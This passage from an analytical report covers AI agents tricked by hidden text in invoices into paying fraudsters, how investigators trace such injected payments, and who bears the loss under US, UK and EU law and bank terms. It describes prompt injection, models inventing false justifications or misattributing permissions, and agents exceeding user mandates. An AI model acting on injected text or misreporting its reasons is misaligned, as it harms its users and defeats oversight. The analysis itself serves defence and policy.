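A record protected against tampering can still be incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt AGATE's graphs from its stored events, the results matched the graphs made during the run in all 63 scenarios on both platforms tested. The match shows that the events and graphs agree, but both would be wrong if the software had missed an event or recorded it incorrectly. In one earlier deployment, a tool had an effect about 25 seconds after it finished, and the record had no entry for that effect.

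Comparing records from separate systems is a better test of completeness. In the same deployment, all 37 runs and 37 tool calls matched the log kept by the agent's own software. The comparison also exposed one recorded run that had never happened. In the invoice case, the investigator could compare the provider's record with the bank's list of payments and the email provider's list of messages.

A full record also contains private emails and perhaps passwords. AGATE hides sensitive fields before it stores them, which is good practice, but an exact rerun requires the original text the model received. A provider could keep an encrypted full copy for a limited time and open it only if someone disputes a payment.

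### Asking the agent why it paid

Text that misleads an agent about a payment can also distort the agent's explanation of it, so asking the agent for its reasons is unreliable, though much easier. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, does not use such explanations because a compromised model can invent a justification for a harmful action afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did something similar in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, when it attributed the attacker's claim of permission to the user.

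A model can give a false answer even to a narrow question about where a detail came from. Agent-Sentry has the model report the source of each detail in a tool call, but Sequeira and colleagues warn that these reports can be wrong or influenced by an attacker. Their software therefore searches the outside text for each value. If the model attributes an account number to the owner but the same number appears in an email, the software treats this as a warning sign.

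A model judging another agent's action may also generate justifications for it. To avoid this, ProvenanceGuard's final check prompts the model for reasonable actions without showing it the one the agent proposed.

The agent's explanation can still suggest where to look. If it mentions a notice about new bank details, the investigator can find that notice, remove it and rerun the model.

### The passage, the account and the author

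If the reruns show that the hidden sentence caused the agent to send the money to the new account, the investigator still doesn't yet know who wrote the sentence or who posted it.

The passage may have reached the model indirectly. If the agent saved the new account number in its memory on Monday and used it on Friday, the text just before the payment would contain only the agent's own note. NeuroTaint can connect such a note to the original document if the system was recording on both days. In tests with Mem0, a memory system for agents, it found the connection in seven of the ten scenarios that contained one.

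The investigator needs records from outside the agent, not an analysis of the model, to find the account that posted the passage. The email provider can show which account sent the invoice, and a website may have a log of who edited a page. In the Cline case, GitHub could identify the account that opened an issue, because every issue is linked to an account.

Identifying the author is a separate task, and rerunning the model cannot help with it, because the hidden sentence would have the same effect whoever wrote it. The investigator might use login records, or ask the receiving bank who opened the new account, though that person may be acting for someone else. If the fraudster had broken into the real supplier's mailbox, the investigator could identify the hidden sentence and the email account that sent it, and still accuse the wrong person.

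## Whom do current law and bank terms treat as having acted?

Whether a court would treat the £940 payment as the owner's act depends on the country, on whether the payer is a business or a consumer, and on what the payer agreed with the bank. Finding the hidden sentence, or even its author, does not settle this.

In the United States, nobody can sue an AI agent itself. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), which reports an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, explains that software has no legal personality there. It therefore cannot own property, owe money or pay damages, and a court has to attribute its actions to a person or company, such as its user, developer or operator. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A firm's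 AI agent therefore cannot be its agent in the legal sense, although a human bookkeeper can.

### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that every US state except New York has enacted. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. The official comments describe an "electronic agent" as a tool and count its acts as those of the person using it. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew of the agents' actions.

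In their comments, the drafters assumed that software stays within its preset programming, but they added that AI programs might one day act autonomously and that courts could then interpret the definition to fit.

Section 9 also makes the effect of a record depend on the context in which someone created it. Suppose the false invoice had led the agent to accept a two-year maintenance contract. The acceptance would probably count as the firm's, because the firm's own software sent it. The fraudster still couldn't enforce the contract, since ordinary contract law lets a victim of fraud cancel. UETA's own rule for mistakes wouldn't cover the agent's error, because it applies only to mistakes that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent.

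The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves the question of when an action is attributable to other law.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, deals more directly with unexpected actions. Between the parties to a contract, an automated system's action is attributed to whomever their agreed procedure identifies, or otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But if the user could not reasonably have expected the action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party cannot rely on it. A fraudster who planted the instruction obviously knew, but a stationery supplier that received an order for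 400 boxes of paper instead of 40 might not have. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

When both sides use software, it can be hard to say who knew what. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trading firm knew that other traders were buying cryptocurrency from its program by mistake, at about 250 times the market price. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, because the program always responded to the same inputs in the same way. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a language model, whose developer can't predict each response.

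A payment to a fraudster also leaves the real supplier unpaid. If the fraudster imitated the supplier, the firm normally still owes the bill. It is less clear whether the firm still owes it if the fraudster broke into the supplier's mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer paid about $736,000 to a hacker who had sent new bank details from the seller's email account. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether the buyer or the seller had been better placed to prevent the loss. A court could apply the same test to a firm that let software accept new bank details from an email.

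### A business payment in the United States

UETA and E-SIGN do not govern the bank transfer itself. For businesses, that is mainly the job of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has enacted. Suppose the small firm is American, the payment is $940, and the agent sends the order with the firm's login. Whether the bank has to refund it depends on three provisions:

1. Under section 4A-202(a), the firm is responsible for an order it authorised, or one that binds it under the law of agency.
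2. Under section 4A-202(b), the firm can be responsible even for an order it did not authorise. The firm and the bank must have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure for verifying orders. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith, followed the procedure and respected any written limits the firm had set.
3. Under section 4A-203, the loss returns to the bank if the firm proves that the order was not the work, even indirectly, of certain people. These are anyone the firm had entrusted with its payments, anyone who had gained access to its payment systems, and anyone who had obtained security information from a source it controlled.

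The bank would probably succeed under the second provision, because the login was correct and this kind of security procedure checks who sent an order, not whether the order is sensible. In its online banking agreement, Citi (2026) has customers accept that its procedures are "not intended to detect errors in the content of your instructions". The same agreement states that the receiving bank may pay by account number even if the number doesn't belong to the named payee. Article 4A generally allows this when the receiving bank doesn't know of the mismatch. An order with the real supplier's name and the fraudster's account number would therefore go through.

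The third provision is harder to apply. The agent isn't a person, so the bank would struggle to describe it as someone entrusted with payments. The fraudster is a person and indirectly caused the order, but never logged in to anything. A court would have to decide whether sending text that steers the firm's software counts as gaining access to the firm's payment systems. The drafters completed Article 4A in 1989 and had no reason to consider this question.

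Written limits would protect the firm better. If the firm had instructed the bank to pay only accounts on a verified list and the bank had ignored the instruction, the bank could not rely on the second provision. The instruction would work much like the narrow AP2 mandate. But a bank need not follow an instruction that conflicts with its written agreement with the customer. Citi's business terms take precedence over other documents on what each user may do, so a firm that banks there would need to check that those terms don't override its instruction.

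### A consumer's payment in the United States

Consumers have stronger rights under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it. Both cover accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A transfer is "unauthorized" if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit.

A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning about the theft can lose at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and the consumer can lose more by failing to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it. The consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits. In court, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

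There is an exception if the consumer has given someone a card or password. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority they were given.

Suppose a homeowner gives an agent her bank login and asks it to pay her plumber. The agent reads a false invoice and sends $940 to a fraudster. The bank could make two arguments that would each leave her with the loss. It could argue that she made the transfer herself, using a tool, or that the company running the agent made it and she had given that company her login.

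She could reply that the fraudster initiated the transfer through her agent. The commentary helps her a little, because it treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the consumer's means of access through fraud or robbery, but this fraudster never had her login. The text of the rules seems to favour the bank, although it was written with people who borrow a card in mind, and a court might decline to extend the exception to software that a stranger has misled.

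Her case would be much stronger if the hidden text had made the agent reveal her login and the fraudster had then used it. The fraudster would be a person without authority who had obtained access through fraud, and she would not have given them anything. Regulation E would probably protect her only against this second attack, though she could lose the same $940 in either.

Banks' own lawyers have not assumed that the exception will protect banks. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned in January that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability" under these rules. Agent providers may also have duties under Regulation E, which can apply to a company that does not hold the consumer's account if the company issues a card or code for accessing the account and has no agreement with the bank about this service.

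A bank can't avoid the Act by contract, because section 914 prohibits any agreement with a consumer that waives a right the Act confers. This limited what the banks could achieve by rewriting their terms in November 2026.

### Banks restrict outside agents

According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, the bank trade group held a symposium in autumn 2025 on how consumer protection should apply to payments by agents. The issue became more urgent in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant for consumers.

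*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes three banks' restrictions on AI agents in October. JPMorgan Chase announced on its quarterly results call that it would block outside agents from client accounts until it had finished its own protective tools, because it feared "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments agents authorised. It wanted a human to approve money leaving an account and was working with agent providers so that consumers could trace money an agent had moved. Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, though customers could still share account information through some open banking services.

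PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of the largest US banks turned away agents using a customer's login. The banks could not always enforce this. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that several had found agents operating inside accounts with logins customers had supplied. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a user had directed an agent's activity, and one executive said it was hard to tell whether the user had even authorised the agent. Morgan Stanley began blocking agents too, although its spokesperson said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

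Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. Albu cites the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, who reported an average rate of 0.1% on US checking accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. The economist also saw a wider risk, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans. The worries about fraud are still real, but customers have reason to question whether a complete ban is for their protection.

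### The new terms

In November, Citi added a section on third-party AI agents to its online agreement. Citi cautions customers against using these agents, but if a customer gives one access anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". This applies even when the agent's actions "conflict with any prompts or other instructions provided by You". If the login leaks from the agent to someone else, Citi will treat that person's actions as authorised too.

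Wells Fargo may treat requests from an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, under which the bank treats the customer as having personally started and approved an agent's transactions, "without further verification". The changes took effect on 24 November. PNC and Citizens also made customers liable for what agents do with their accounts, according to a blog post by Inteligencia (2026), *AI Agent Liability*.

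| Subject | Citi | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by an outside agent | Count as authorised by the customer | Count as initiated and authorised by the customer |
| Who must monitor the agent | Customer | Customer |
| The bank's own AI tools | The new section does not apply | A customer who lets someone else into an account answers for what that person does with them |
| Blocking outside agents | At any time, without notice | The bank may restrict or block certain tools |

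Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for everything done by those they had allowed to use their accounts. Their transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", counted as authorised by the customer unless the law prohibited this. The November change extends much the same approach to software. However, reading a stranger's email can give the stranger control of an AI agent, but not usually of a human bookkeeper.

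Read literally, Citi's terms treat the payment as the homeowner's own because she gave the agent her login and the agent made the payment. The terms make her responsible for "unintended actions performed by the third-party AI Agent", a phrase that fits a payment made on injected instructions well. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether the agent had authority.

### Whether the terms would hold up

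Citi's agreement makes customers responsible for an agent's errors and unintended actions "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". The sentence about leaked logins contains no such exception, but the Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to consumers whether or not the contract mentions it. A clause that made the homeowner pay for a thief's transfers would probably be an invalid waiver. Regulation E also requires Citi to investigate a transfer that a consumer reports as unauthorised, normally within ten business days, or within 45 days in most cases if it provisionally returns the money.

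The terms have more legal support when an agent misuses an account it has permission to use, because Regulation E already makes the consumer liable if someone they gave access to exceeds their authority. The bank would have relied on that rule anyway in the homeowner's original case, so the new clause may add little.

A small firm can't use the consumer Act, and Citi's business terms make the firm responsible for unauthorised access by third parties using its login. But Article 4A largely prevents banks and customers from changing its rules on unauthorised orders by agreement. If the bank had no commercially reasonable security procedure, a clause calling every agent's payment "authorized" might not substitute for one.

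The main consumer objection is that the terms are unfair. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies for this reason. The regulators' position seems to have become more complicated since October, when Albu reported that they had privately welcomed the restrictions on access. Officials also thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

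Customers can also object that the terms make them monitor software whose workings they can't see. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a November conference panel that discussed a similar difficulty for banks, which may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Citi's terms deal with that uncertainty by making the customer's instructions irrelevant.

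Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that the federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance all year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to cover them. Lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

### The AI AGENT Act

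Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. Luitel describes it in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). The bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one with authority to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. Such agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they did for users. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority and for keeping auditable records.

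In the invoice case, a standard for verifying delegation might help show what limits the owner had set. But Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable link between different companies' records, which the shirt dispute lacked.

The proposal is still a bill. It will lapse if the current Congress ends in early January 2027 without passing it, and Warner or another member would then have to reintroduce it.

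### Consent and proof in the United Kingdom

The original invoice example is British, so the Payment Services Regulations 2017 apply. Under regulation 67, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance but must do so in the form agreed with the bank.

The bank would argue that the owner consented to a series of payments when they let the agent pay invoices under £1,000. The owner would reply that the series covered only real suppliers. Abbasova notes in the RUSI commentary that the regulations do not specify whether an owner who sets up an agent consents only to payments to verified accounts or also lets it choose who gets paid. An instruction such as "pay only the accounts on this list" would therefore help the owner prevent a dispute, and would also help them in one if they could prove they had given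 it.

Regulation 75 limits what the bank can prove with its records alone. If the owner denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and that no technical fault affected it. Its record that someone used the correct login or key is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the owner authorised the payment. The regulation thus distinguishes key-holder from intent non-repudiation, though lawmakers wrote it with stolen cards in mind. By contrast, Citi's US terms make the bank's records conclusive "unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary".

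The phrase "not necessarily sufficient" leaves room for a court to accept the login together with other evidence, which could include the agent's own records. A CaMeL log, for example, could help the owner by showing that the account number came from an email, and help the bank by showing that the decision to pay came from the owner's request.

If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The owner may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone misappropriated the login, and all of it if the owner was grossly negligent in protecting the login. The bank could argue that giving the login to an agent against its terms was grossly negligent. Large companies can agree to give up some of these protections, including regulation 75, but microbusinesses, which have fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than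 €2 million, cannot.

The agent's provider might also be liable for the payment. If the provider is licensed to start payments from customers' bank accounts without holding the money itself, it must prove that its part of the process worked properly. The bank still refunds the customer first, but can recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible.

The owner would have difficulty suing the bank for following the order. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a couple sent £700,000 to fraudsters who had deceived them, and the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction. The bank's duty is different when someone acting for the customer gives the order and the bank has reason to suspect them of fraud. A routine £940 payment would give it little reason to suspect anything, even if a court treated the software like a dishonest employee.

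### When the fraudster deceives software

If the payment was authorised, the owner may have another way to recover the money. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The scheme covers microbusinesses as well as consumers and charities. When it began, victims could recover up to £85,000, usually within five business days, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The bank could deduct up to £100, so the owner in the invoice case would get back at least £840.

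The scheme applies when a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money. The owner was not deceived in the ordinary sense, because they never saw the hidden text and never decided to make this payment. Abbasova points out that the rules do not specify what happens when the fraudster manipulates software instead. A bank could therefore reject the first claim because the owner had authorised the agent, and the second because nobody had deceived the owner.

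The owner could argue that a fraudster who deceives a firm's payment software has deceived the firm. It also matters under the rules whether the money went to someone the payer did not intend to pay, and here it did. An ombudsman or a court might well accept this argument, since the scheme exists to protect people from fraudulent transfers, but the wording does not guarantee it.

Closing the gap may not require a new Act of Parliament. The phrase about deceiving a consumer comes from the payment regulator's rules. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the regulator to create the scheme, refers more broadly to payment orders carried out "subsequent to fraud or dishonesty". An injected payment fits that description.

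Even under a generous reading, a warning could jeopardize the owner's reimbursement. UK banks check whether the payee's name matches the account and warn the payer if it doesn't. They can refuse reimbursement if a customer is grossly negligent in ignoring a specific warning, unless the customer is vulnerable. In the invoice case, the warning might go only to the agent, and the rules don't make clear whether the owner would then have ignored it.

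### Signatures and defective products in the European Union

The EU's current payment law, the second Payment Services Directive, has essentially the same rules on consent and proof, because the UK based its regulations on the directive. Euro-area banks have also had to check payees' names since October 2025. The EU has separate rules for electronic signatures, which raise a question about agents that hold their own keys.

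Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. An "advanced" signature also requires a signing key that the person can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. An owner who confirms each payment on their phone can meet this condition, even if a specialist company stores the key. It is doubtful that the owner meets it if an agent can use the key without the owner's confirmation, because a stranger's email could then cause the agent to sign.

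A company can use an electronic seal instead. An advanced seal requires the company to control the key but does not require sole control, so it suits automated signing better. A "qualified" seal, the most strictly regulated kind, creates a legal presumption that the data is unaltered and that its stated origin is correct. If the firm's agent had applied one to the £940 payment order, the presumption would connect the order to the firm, but the seal, like any signature, would not show who had chosen the account.

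A customer might also claim that the agent was defective because it followed the hidden instruction. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless, and its liability does not shrink if a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. Courts can require the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

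But the directive would not help the firm recover the £940. It compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. A payment to the wrong account is a purely financial loss, which it does not cover. The directive could apply if hidden text in an email made a consumer's agent delete family photographs. The consumer would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss, although a court can presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. To recover the invoice payment, the firm would have to rely on its contract with the provider or on national law.

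## How should responsibility for an injected action be divided?

Current law often leaves the customer or the bank with the loss from an injected payment, under rules that lawmakers wrote with human payers in mind. Whether that is fair depends partly on what "responsible" means. The word covers four questions, which have different answers in the invoice case.

| Question | Answer in the invoice case |
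|---|---|
| Who caused the payment? | The fraudster, but also the owner who asked for invoices to be paid and the companies whose software and accounts made it possible |
| Whose act was it? | The decision to pay invoices was the owner's, and the choice of account was the fraudster's |
| Who is to blame? | The fraudster, and anyone else who was careless |
| Who should pay? | Possibly someone who did nothing wrong, if the fraudster can't be found |

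The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability, which help to separate the middle two questions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, an action is attributable to someone when it comes from their own values and so reveals something about them. Accountability concerns the demands people make of each other and how they may respond when someone fails to meet them. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, summarises it as whether it is fair to sanction a person for an action.

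Sending £940 to a stranger's account shows nothing about the owner's values, because the owner never chose that account. But if the owner had switched off a warning about new accounts to save time, others could fairly criticise that choice. Neither point settles who should pay, since an insurer, for example, pays for accidents that it neither caused nor could have prevented.

### Responsibility gaps

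Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible when a machine does something its makers and users could not predict. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody can justly be blamed for what the machine does.

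An injected payment fits this argument only partly. Nobody can predict exactly which sentence will mislead a model, but the fraudster intended the result and brought it about. The developer also knows that some injections will succeed, even if it can't say which. Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly advertising its dangers.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), replies that AI accidents usually have too many responsible people, not too few. He starts from a lorry driver who kills a child through pure bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would be callous to walk away as if the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that a person can be "answerable" without being at fault. In his view, the driver owes the family an explanation because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against.

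By the same reasoning, when several people together cause a harm, each is answerable for the whole of it, though not solely. If the agent's provider and the bank both had a duty to guard against payment fraud, neither could avoid explaining its part by blaming the other.

Most philosophers do not recognise this kind of responsibility, and Kiener does not present his argument as conclusive. Even if he is right, a company could meet its duty by showing that it took proper care, and the owner would still have lost £940.

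### The fraudster and the innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through someone who does not know what is happening. *11.3 Innocent agency*, from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, describes an 1840 English case in which a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison, called it medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder.

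Under the Australian code, the offender must have the state of mind that the crime requires and must have caused another person's conduct that would have been a crime if the offender had done it. The fraudster who writes the hidden text meets these conditions, except that the code refers to "another person", and an AI agent is not one. This should not matter much, because a US treatise, *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, also covers offenders who use an "innocent instrumentality", and a court could treat the agent as the fraudster's tool.

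*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent told to make money sets up an illegal pyramid scheme on its own. There may be nobody to convict, because neither the user nor the developer intended the crime and software cannot have criminal intent. An injection does involve criminal intent, because a person wrote the text in order to steal.

Convicting that person is still unlikely to recover the money. Suppose there is a 20% chance of identifying the fraudster, a 50% chance that they are somewhere the courts can reach, and a 30% chance that they still have the money. These invented figures give a 3% chance of recovery, worth about £28 on a loss of £940, which is less than any lawyer would cost. The argument is therefore mostly about how to divide the loss among people who did not commit the fraud.

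### The user who chose to delegate

The owner decided to use an agent, saves time by using it, and can set how much it may spend without asking. If owners never bore a loss, they would have less reason to keep cautious settings on. Citi and Wells Fargo take this position in their terms. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, also urged customers in October to understand the risks of a "liability transfer", according to RUSI. Krook goes further and proposes strict criminal liability, which requires no proof of fault, for users who take commonly known risks with agents.

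The main objection to holding users responsible is that they control very little of what an agent does. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares such a user to someone who hires an independent contractor. The client sets the goal but not the methods, and is not generally liable for the contractor's negligence.

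The contractor comparison is weaker for the invoice, because the contractor rule protects a client from claims by other people, whereas the microbusiness has lost its own money. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) separates the problem of people who voluntarily rely on an agent from that of the developer's and deployer's liability to outsiders. A person who chose to take a risk has a weaker claim than a bystander.

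However, the owner could not see the hidden text and may not have known that such attacks were possible. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on the nearest human even though they had little control. The case against the owner is therefore much stronger if they ignored a clear warning than if they used the agent as its provider recommended.

### The operator who set the permissions

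Surapani and colleagues hold that an operator "assumes operational responsibility" for the agent it configures. In the invoice example, the operator is the company that provides the agent, and it could have required every new account number to come from a trusted source. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would make agent providers primarily responsible for unsafe automation under their control, for actions outside the user's permission, and for failing to keep required logs.

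*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) argues that because a company usually answers for its employees' mistakes at work, it should also answer for those of an AI agent doing the same job. Otherwise it could reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. This is a good reason to make a company compensate outsiders its agent harms, but it does not help divide a loss between the microbusiness and its provider, because both deployed the agent in some sense.

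The same study looks at how mock jurors reassign fault they had placed on an AI system. The system can't pay, so its share has to go to someone else. Suppose jurors assign 40% of the fault for the £940 payment to the agent, 40% to its provider and 20% to the owner. The owner recovers £752 if the provider absorbs the agent's share, but £376 if the owner absorbs it.

A provider could reply that the payment was within the limits the owner had agreed to, and that customers want agents that don't keep interrupting them. It could also use a contract to make the owner bear the loss. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that contracts between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators, as reported in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Courts may also look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

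### The developer of the model

Developers sell models knowing that some injections will work, and several publish the success rates. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that claimants will argue that an agent was defective because it lacked guardrails or did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. A court would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers, operators and users from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

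An older argument concerns who can best absorb a loss. In *Escola* (1944), a Californian case about an exploding soft-drink bottle, Justice Traynor wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* applies this reasoning to companies that train and deploy AI. Losing £940 could hurt a microbusiness badly, while a developer with a million customers could cover it by charging each a tenth of a penny.

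But most of the safer designs are outside the model. A supplier register or CaMeL's interpreter is part of the agent's software, and a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has connected it to a bank account. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues legal statements on new technology, thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse.

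Because injection is a well-known attack, the second exception could matter a great deal. It applies most naturally to a developer that also sells a finished agent with a payment tool, since the developer then chose the permissions too. Holding a developer liable for every successful injection, whatever its customers had built, would be harder to justify while nobody knows how to train a model that resists all injections.

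### The bank or merchant

Banks can stop a payment after everyone else has failed to. The receiving bank also provided the fraudster's account and can look for suspicious patterns in it. The UK's reimbursement scheme already makes the sending and receiving banks share the cost when a fraudster deceives a person, so extending it to cases where the fraudster manipulates software would not require a new principle. *Delegation Rights* supports a narrower duty, under which the company that hosts an account would be responsible for negligent authentication and for refusing to honour valid delegation records.

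But the £940 order looked normal to the sending bank, because it had valid credentials and the bank never saw the invoice. If banks had to cover every mistake by software they did not choose, they would have a stronger reason to block outside agents altogether.

An honest merchant has an even better defence. If an injection on one website makes an agent buy unwanted shoes from another, the shop has delivered what the agent ordered and could not have known about the attack. This defence might be weaker if the injection was hidden in a customer review on the shop's own page, because the shop could have removed it.

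### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

In such disputes, economists and lawyers often look for the least-cost avoider, the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If that party must pay for the harm, it has a reason to prevent it. Wagman suggests using this test to decide in advance who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate, partly because insurers can price a risk once it is clear who is liable for it.

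To apply the test to the invoice fraud, we need the expected loss. Let n be the number of injected invoices a firm receives in a year, p the chance that its agent pays one, and d the amount of each payment. Then

L = n × p × d

If a firm receives 40 such invoices for £940 each and the agent pays 0.5% of them, L is £188 a year. A measure that costs c and prevents a share e of the loss leaves a total cost of

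T = c + (1 − e) × L

The table compares four measures, each taken on its own. All the figures are invented. The firm pays 500 invoices a year, ten of them to new accounts, and the owner's time is worth £30 an hour.

| Who acts | Measure | Yearly cost per firm | Loss prevented | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | £0 | 0% | £188.00 | £188.00 |
| Owner | Compares every account number by hand and phones about new ones | £325 | 90% | £18.80 | £343.80 |
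| Operator | Software compares the numbers, and the owner phones about new ones | £95 | 90% | £18.80 | £113.80 |
| Developer | Trains the model against more attacks | £60 | 50% | £94.00 | £154.00 |
| Bank | Screens receiving accounts for signs of fraud | £15 | 30% | £131.60 | £146.60 |

The operator's measure has the lowest total, although £75 of its £95 cost is the owner's time on the phone. A sensible rule here would make the operator pay if it did not build the check, and the owner pay if they ignored it. Once the check is in place, the bank's screening would cost £15 and prevent only another £5.64 of loss, so it would not be worth adding.

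Different facts can change the answer. A firm that pays 52 new tradespeople a year would spend £390 on phone calls, making the bank's screening the cheapest measure. If the developer could spread the cost of its training over twelve times as many firms, each firm's share would be £5 and the total would be £99, making the developer the least-cost avoider.

With a weaker model that pays 5% of injected invoices, the expected loss rises to £1,880. The operator's check is still the best single measure, but it now leaves £188 of expected loss. Adding the bank's screening would then save more than it cost, and so would adding the developer's training after that, if each measure stops the same share of whatever the others miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party with no liability will invest too little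 in preventing it, and that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for agents in this way.

The test is hard to apply because nobody seems to have published the real costs, and an owner may be unable to estimate them. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking instead who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That favours making operators and developers liable, since they can see attacks across thousands of firms. The test also ignores how badly a loss would hurt the person who bears it.

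### How card fraud divides the loss

Card payments already divide responsibility in this way. When a criminal copies a credit card, the cardholder usually loses little or nothing, and US law limits a consumer's liability to $50. Cardholders can do little to stop copying. The card networks' rules divide most of the loss between banks and shops, which choose the technology that makes copying easy or hard.

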